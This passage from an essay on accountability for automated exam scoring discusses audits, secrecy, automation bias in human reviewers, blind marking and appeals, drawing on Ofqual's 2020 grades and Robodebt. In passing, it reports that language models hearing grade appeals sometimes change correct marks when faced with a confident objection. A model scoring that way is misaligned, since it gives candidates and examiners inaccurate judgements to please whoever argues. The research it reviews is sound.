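An independent auditor needs access to the engine and should also be able to have people mark a random sample of real answers, compare the results for different groups, and submit altered essays to see whether padding or a memorised passage raises the score. The audit also has to follow answers through the whole system, because faults like the one at IELTS can arise between programs.

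Few people are in a position to do all this:

| Possible auditor | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exam regulator | Documents and systems of the bodies it regulates | Has no power over other tests, and may keep findings private |
| Government that buys the scoring | Whatever the contract allows | May rely on the company's own analysis |
| Experts hired by the provider | Possibly everything, under a confidentiality agreement | The provider chooses them and may control publication |
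| Outside researchers | Published figures, and sometimes a practice version | Cannot test the live engine |
| Candidates | Their own answers, if they can get them | Cannot detect a pattern |

New Zealand's literacy test comes closest to a good example, because researchers from outside the exam authority reviewed its scoring engine and published detailed results. In Texas, the company that makes the state's scoring engine did the main comparison of its scores with human marks.

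Providers' technical manuals usually describe the test, the qualities the scoring engine measures, the reliability of the scores and their overall agreement with human markers. They are less likely to include agreement for each language group, results for disabled candidates, the number of scores changed on review or a history of past faults, so readers can learn little from them about how often the scoring fails.

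### The arguments for secrecy

Companies keep details of their engines private mainly because engines cost a lot to develop and competitors could copy them, and because coaching schools could use the details to raise scores without improving anyone's English. The AERA, APA and NCME Standards allow developers to publish only a general description for either reason, and suggest that independent experts could examine the rest in confidence.

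The risk of coaching is a strong argument for keeping some information secret. If Pearson published its list of known templates, influencers would soon recommend different ones. Exact feature weights would show candidates how many words to add and which phrases to memorise. But secrecy offers only limited protection, because coaches worked out that e-rater rewarded length even though they hadn't seen its weights. If an engine's scores become invalid once people know what it rewards, the engine has a more serious flaw than a lack of secrecy.

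Neither the risk of coaching nor the protection of trade secrets justifies withholding information such as the number of rescores that succeeded last year, the average gap between human and machine marks for Vietnamese speakers, or the date of the last software update. This information wouldn't help a coach prepare candidates or a competitor build a scoring engine. It might embarrass the provider, but that is a poor reason for secrecy about a test used to decide who gets a visa.

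An individual's answers fall in between, because they can reveal questions that the provider wants to reuse. The provider could let the candidate read them under supervision, or release them once it retires the questions. GCSE candidates can see their marked scripts partly because exam boards write new papers every year. When a provider saves money by reusing questions, candidates lose the chance to check their own marks.

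## Whether human review and appeals catch automated errors

Human review is the usual protection against a scoring engine's mistakes. Ofqual requires a human marker, the GDPR provides for human intervention after some automated decisions, and several test providers sell a rescore. Review works only if the reviewer notices that the machine was wrong. If it happens on request, the candidate also has to suspect a mistake and ask. Experiments and past failures give reasons to doubt that reviewers will notice errors and that candidates will challenge them.

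### Teachers who saw a wrong mark first

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five parts, and a checklist showed which ones the pupil had got right. About half the teachers saw work with four parts right, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one part right, which deserved a 2, so the suggested mark was always wrong by three points. A randomly assigned label attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

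| Suggested mark of 5 | Mark deserved | Teachers' average error, "colleague" label | Teachers' average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.3 of a mark after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or 22% of the average error under the "colleague" label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. The result for harsh marks matters more for appeals because candidates rarely complain about a mark that is too high.

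Even with the checklist, the teachers' marks were wrong by about half as much as the suggested mark. Anchoring may not explain all of this error, because some teachers may have been generous or strict for other reasons, and no group marked the work without a suggestion. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the AI label, but not the full effect of a suggested mark. A further trial by the same researchers, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), includes the missing comparison by assigning teachers to see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with an explanation.

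The reason for the label's effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers thinking the AI was more competent, but also report that teachers rated the human colleague's ability higher in both scenarios. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, so choosing reviewers who are comfortable with AI may not help.

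People who review real exam essays have no checklist to mark against. They may rely more on the automated system's suggested mark because the right answer is unclear, or examine the work more carefully because a candidate's future depends on it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether people resist it better if they make up their own minds first (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). In one experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements from three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half saw a supposed AI system's verdict before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. The system was right in the first two cases and contradicted the evidence in the third. The wrong verdict made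 people less accurate, especially if they saw it before giving their own.

These participants weren't professionals, but Agudo and colleagues describe similar results from other tasks. In a study of decisions about releasing defendants before trial, people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, then revised their own. They did worse if they saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it. In a study about food, people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, although some still did. When people don't judge first, wrong advice can cause many more errors. In a study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 57% when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable.

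Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopted an AI's bias less when they were warned. Afterwards, 93% of people who were warned said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who weren't.

In blind second marking, the second marker doesn't see the engine's mark and so can't be drawn towards it. This also stops disagreements from being understated. Suppose an essay deserves 8 out of 10, the engine gives it 5, and the provider sends essays to a senior marker when the two marks differ by two or more. A blind marker gives it 8, and the three-mark gap sends it to the senior marker. A marker who sees the 5 and moves halfway towards it gives 6.5. The gap is then only 1.5 marks, so the essay doesn't reach the senior marker.

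In the second case, the provider's statistics would also show closer agreement between human markers and the engine, even though the engine was just as wrong. So when a provider shows markers the engine's scores, agreement between the two isn't good evidence that the engine is valid.

Texas hides the engine's score from its human markers, and IELTS hides the first mark from the examiner who re-marks a paper. The main drawback is that blind marking takes longer, since the marker has to read the whole answer. It also doesn't help with a bias the engine learned from human markers, because the second marker may share it.

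A language model acting as second marker should not see the first score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers had a model score texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after showing it a random low score that they presented as an earlier judge's. They conclude that earlier scores compromise the model's independence. However, they also told the model that the text was a revision and which attempt it was, so they can't isolate the effect of the earlier score. An exam provider can leave all of this information out of the prompt.

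### A course where a language model heard the appeals

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course at a Turkish university that used language models to mark exams and answer appeals. Students received written feedback with their marks and could object through an online form. A model was then given the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the objection, and wrote a reply. The course had more than 850 exam submissions and 185 appeals, 74% of which changed the grade.

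In Texas, only about a fifth of rescoring requests raised a score in 2026. The Turkish students had the advantage of being able to read the reasons for a mark and answer them directly. But the 74% doesn't show how many of the first marks were wrong, because language models sometimes change correct marks in response to a confident objection. Having people mark a sample of the disputed answers blind would show how often this happened.

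The appeals also couldn't show how much scores depended on the choice of model. On the same 73 final exams, GPT-4o gave an average mark of 36.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 43.6. The models put the students in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, so the main difference was that Gemini gave higher marks. A student could win an appeal over a misread line of code without learning that the class average would have been 7.5 marks higher with Gemini.

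### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guides from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these to work, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

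Human reviewers may trust an algorithm too much or overrule it for bad reasons. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores that favour releasing a defendant, and tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations doesn't reliably help, since explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

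Green also objects that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even if everyone follows it. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and moves the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the system to the employee who failed to catch them. An exam provider could defend a poorly tested scoring engine by pointing to its human reviewers, even if they have only two minutes for each essay.

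Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to include evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

This critique applies strongly to reviewers who approve or change a score they can already see. It applies much less to blind marking, because a blind marker doesn't see the machine's score and so never has to decide whether to trust it. Exams also differ from the court cases in Green's evidence because an examiner can compare an essay with the rubric, while a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will commit another crime.

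Green also acknowledges evidence that staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Human oversight can therefore work in some settings, so it is worth testing in each one. An exam provider could test its reviewers by adding deliberately wrong marks to their ordinary work and counting how many they correct. If they correct few, the provider has no basis for presenting the review as a safeguard.

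### The case for a right to contest

Green is also sceptical of a right to human review after the decision, because it relies on people the decision has already harmed to seek the review. Many of them lack the knowledge or money to do so, and a correction may come too late.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) nevertheless argue that people should have an individual right to challenge significant AI decisions. They base this right on due process, the legal tradition that people should get a fair hearing when a decision seriously affects them. Most American proposals at the time relied on checking whole systems. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to such checks, so evidence that appeals miss many errors doesn't refute their argument. A candidate with a wrong mark has a claim to a correction even if it helps nobody else.

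Ways of contesting a decision differ in whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and in whether it covers only the procedure or also gives people substantive rights. The second distinction is especially useful for exams because PTE's appeals are purely procedural, while a GCSE review also sets a standard for the mark itself.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can also uncover an error that affects many. But this happens only if someone asks why the decision was wrong. The IELTS re-marks, for example, didn't lead Cambridge English to the fault in its software. A provider learns little from an appeal if it only changes the score and refunds the fee.

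The strongest reply to Green's point about the burden on individuals is that someone else can start the review. Texas automatically rescores essays that fall one point below the next level, and English schools request reviews for their students. These arrangements miss some candidates, but they don't depend on a candidate knowing about the service and risking a fee.

### England's 2020 grades

The government cancelled England's exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual designed a statistical model to set grades instead. This was not automated scoring, because students had written no exam answers to score. But the model graded hundreds of thousands of students at once, and Ofqual published detailed results.

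Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains how the model worked. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The model used the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school should get. It then assigned those grades in rank order. In groups of fewer than 15, it gave more weight to the teachers' grades because statistical predictions are unreliable for so few students.

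Suppose a school's teachers propose five As, ten Bs and five Cs for its 20 physics students, but the model predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs. The top two students keep their As, but those ranked third to fifth drop to a B, and those ranked eleventh to fifteenth drop from a B to a C. Eight of the 20 students end up one grade lower than their teachers proposed, regardless of the quality of their work.

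That share is close to the national result for the 718,276 A-level grades:

| Calculated grade compared with the teachers' grade | Share of A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Two or more grades lower | 3.5% |
| One grade lower | 35.6% |
| The same | 58.7% |
| Higher | 2.2% |

About 281,000 grades were therefore lower than the teachers had proposed. Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. But the model could only estimate how many grades were too generous, and couldn't identify which students would have done worse in an exam.

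Ofqual (2020) told MPs that it had expected a very small number of anomalies, such as bright students at schools with a history of low results, and had relied on appeals to correct them. It put these at about 0.2% of grades, so the appeals process was meant for far fewer grades than the model had lowered, which was nearly two in five at A-level.

The grounds for appeal were narrow. Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020) explains that only schools and colleges could appeal, for example because the exam board had used the wrong data or failed to follow its procedures. *A-Levels 2020*, by the higher-education think tank HEPI, reports that Ofqual added examples of grounds shortly before A-level results day, including a school expecting results very different from earlier years because of its students' ability. The third-ranked physics student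 in the example still couldn't win an appeal simply by showing work worth an A.

Ofqual also planned to tell schools which of their students had unusual results and a good case for appeal, as FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports. This was a sensible way to help people who might not have noticed an anomaly. Ministers then announced that students could also appeal based on mock exam results. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, doubted that this would produce valid grades, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, later told MPs that it would have overwhelmed the appeal system (Research Professional News' *Secretary of state says appeal system would have been overwhelmed*).

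Days after the A-level results came out, the calculated grades were withdrawn, and each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. In a statement, Taylor said the model had been "operating exactly as we had intended" and attributed the withdrawal to a loss of public confidence. Students would not accept a lower grade based on rankings and statistics without a chance to show what they could do. Ofqual doubted that a better algorithm would have made much difference, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn similar models.

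After the change, schools appealed against 0.45% of the year's 6.1 million grades, and exam boards changed 18% of those, according to *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2021). About nine in ten appeals concerned mistakes by the school or college. These figures provide little information about the model's accuracy, because by then it could no longer lower anyone's grade.

Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that an appeals process had been essential because schools could supply further evidence about unusual cases. That is right for those cases, but most students with lowered grades objected to the method itself, and an appeal that accepts the method can't settle that objection. They succeeded because the difference between their original and lowered grades was easy to see and affected enough people for a public protest.

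The new grades weren't necessarily more accurate. Ofqual says they were higher on average than the grades students would probably have achieved in exams. Public pressure ended the use of an unfair method, but it was not a way to work out what grade each student deserved.

### Prison risk scores and Australian welfare debts

Examples from outside education show that a reviewer's agreement and a successful appeal can both be misleading. In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

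Officials may be deferring too readily, especially since the program doesn't show them the 18% figure, but the two numbers aren't enough to prove it. The 3.2% covers all assessments, many of which may be easy, and a group with an 18% reoffending rate could still be riskier than other inmates. Similarly, if an exam provider reports that its reviewers rarely change an engine's scores, the engine could be accurate or the reviewers could be accepting whatever it produces.

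Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, shows what can happen when people do appeal. Some welfare benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but to look for overpayments, a computer took yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system could then bill them for benefits they had been entitled to.

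People who received a letter could correct the figures, but they often needed payslips from years earlier. In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about one in five recipients turned out to owe nothing. It took this as a sign that the checking process was working normally, while critics saw it as an error rate. The figure left out people who paid a false debt without challenging it, so it couldn't be used to decide which view was right.

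Some people appealed to a tribunal. In 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against these rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily find out about them. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2020, it promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million.

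Individual appeals identified the central fault more than two years before the scheme ended. The department corrected individual cases but kept using the method, so the appeals did not protect other people.

### Which errors an appeal can find

An appeal works best when a candidate can see that something is wrong, can show it to a reviewer and loses little by asking. A candidate who can see the marked script can notice a missing page or a zero for a full essay and point it out. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the scoring engine works to confirm such an error, and two reviewers will nearly always agree on it.

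An invented example shows how errors can go uncorrected when few candidates request a review. Suppose 1,000 candidates have a wrong score. If half of them suspect it, 40% of those request a review, and reviewers correct 90% of the wrong scores they see, 180 candidates get the right score. If the error is so small that only 2% suspect it, the number falls to about seven. Better reviewers would make little difference in that case, because correcting every wrong score they saw would raise the number only to eight.

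A lower fee or a simpler form would help in the first case, but not much in the second. A small bias against speakers of one language is an example of the second, and finding it requires comparing many engine scores with blind human marks.

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. In an exam, such a right could let an organisation representing those speakers demand the comparison without first finding a candidate who can prove a particular mark was wrong.
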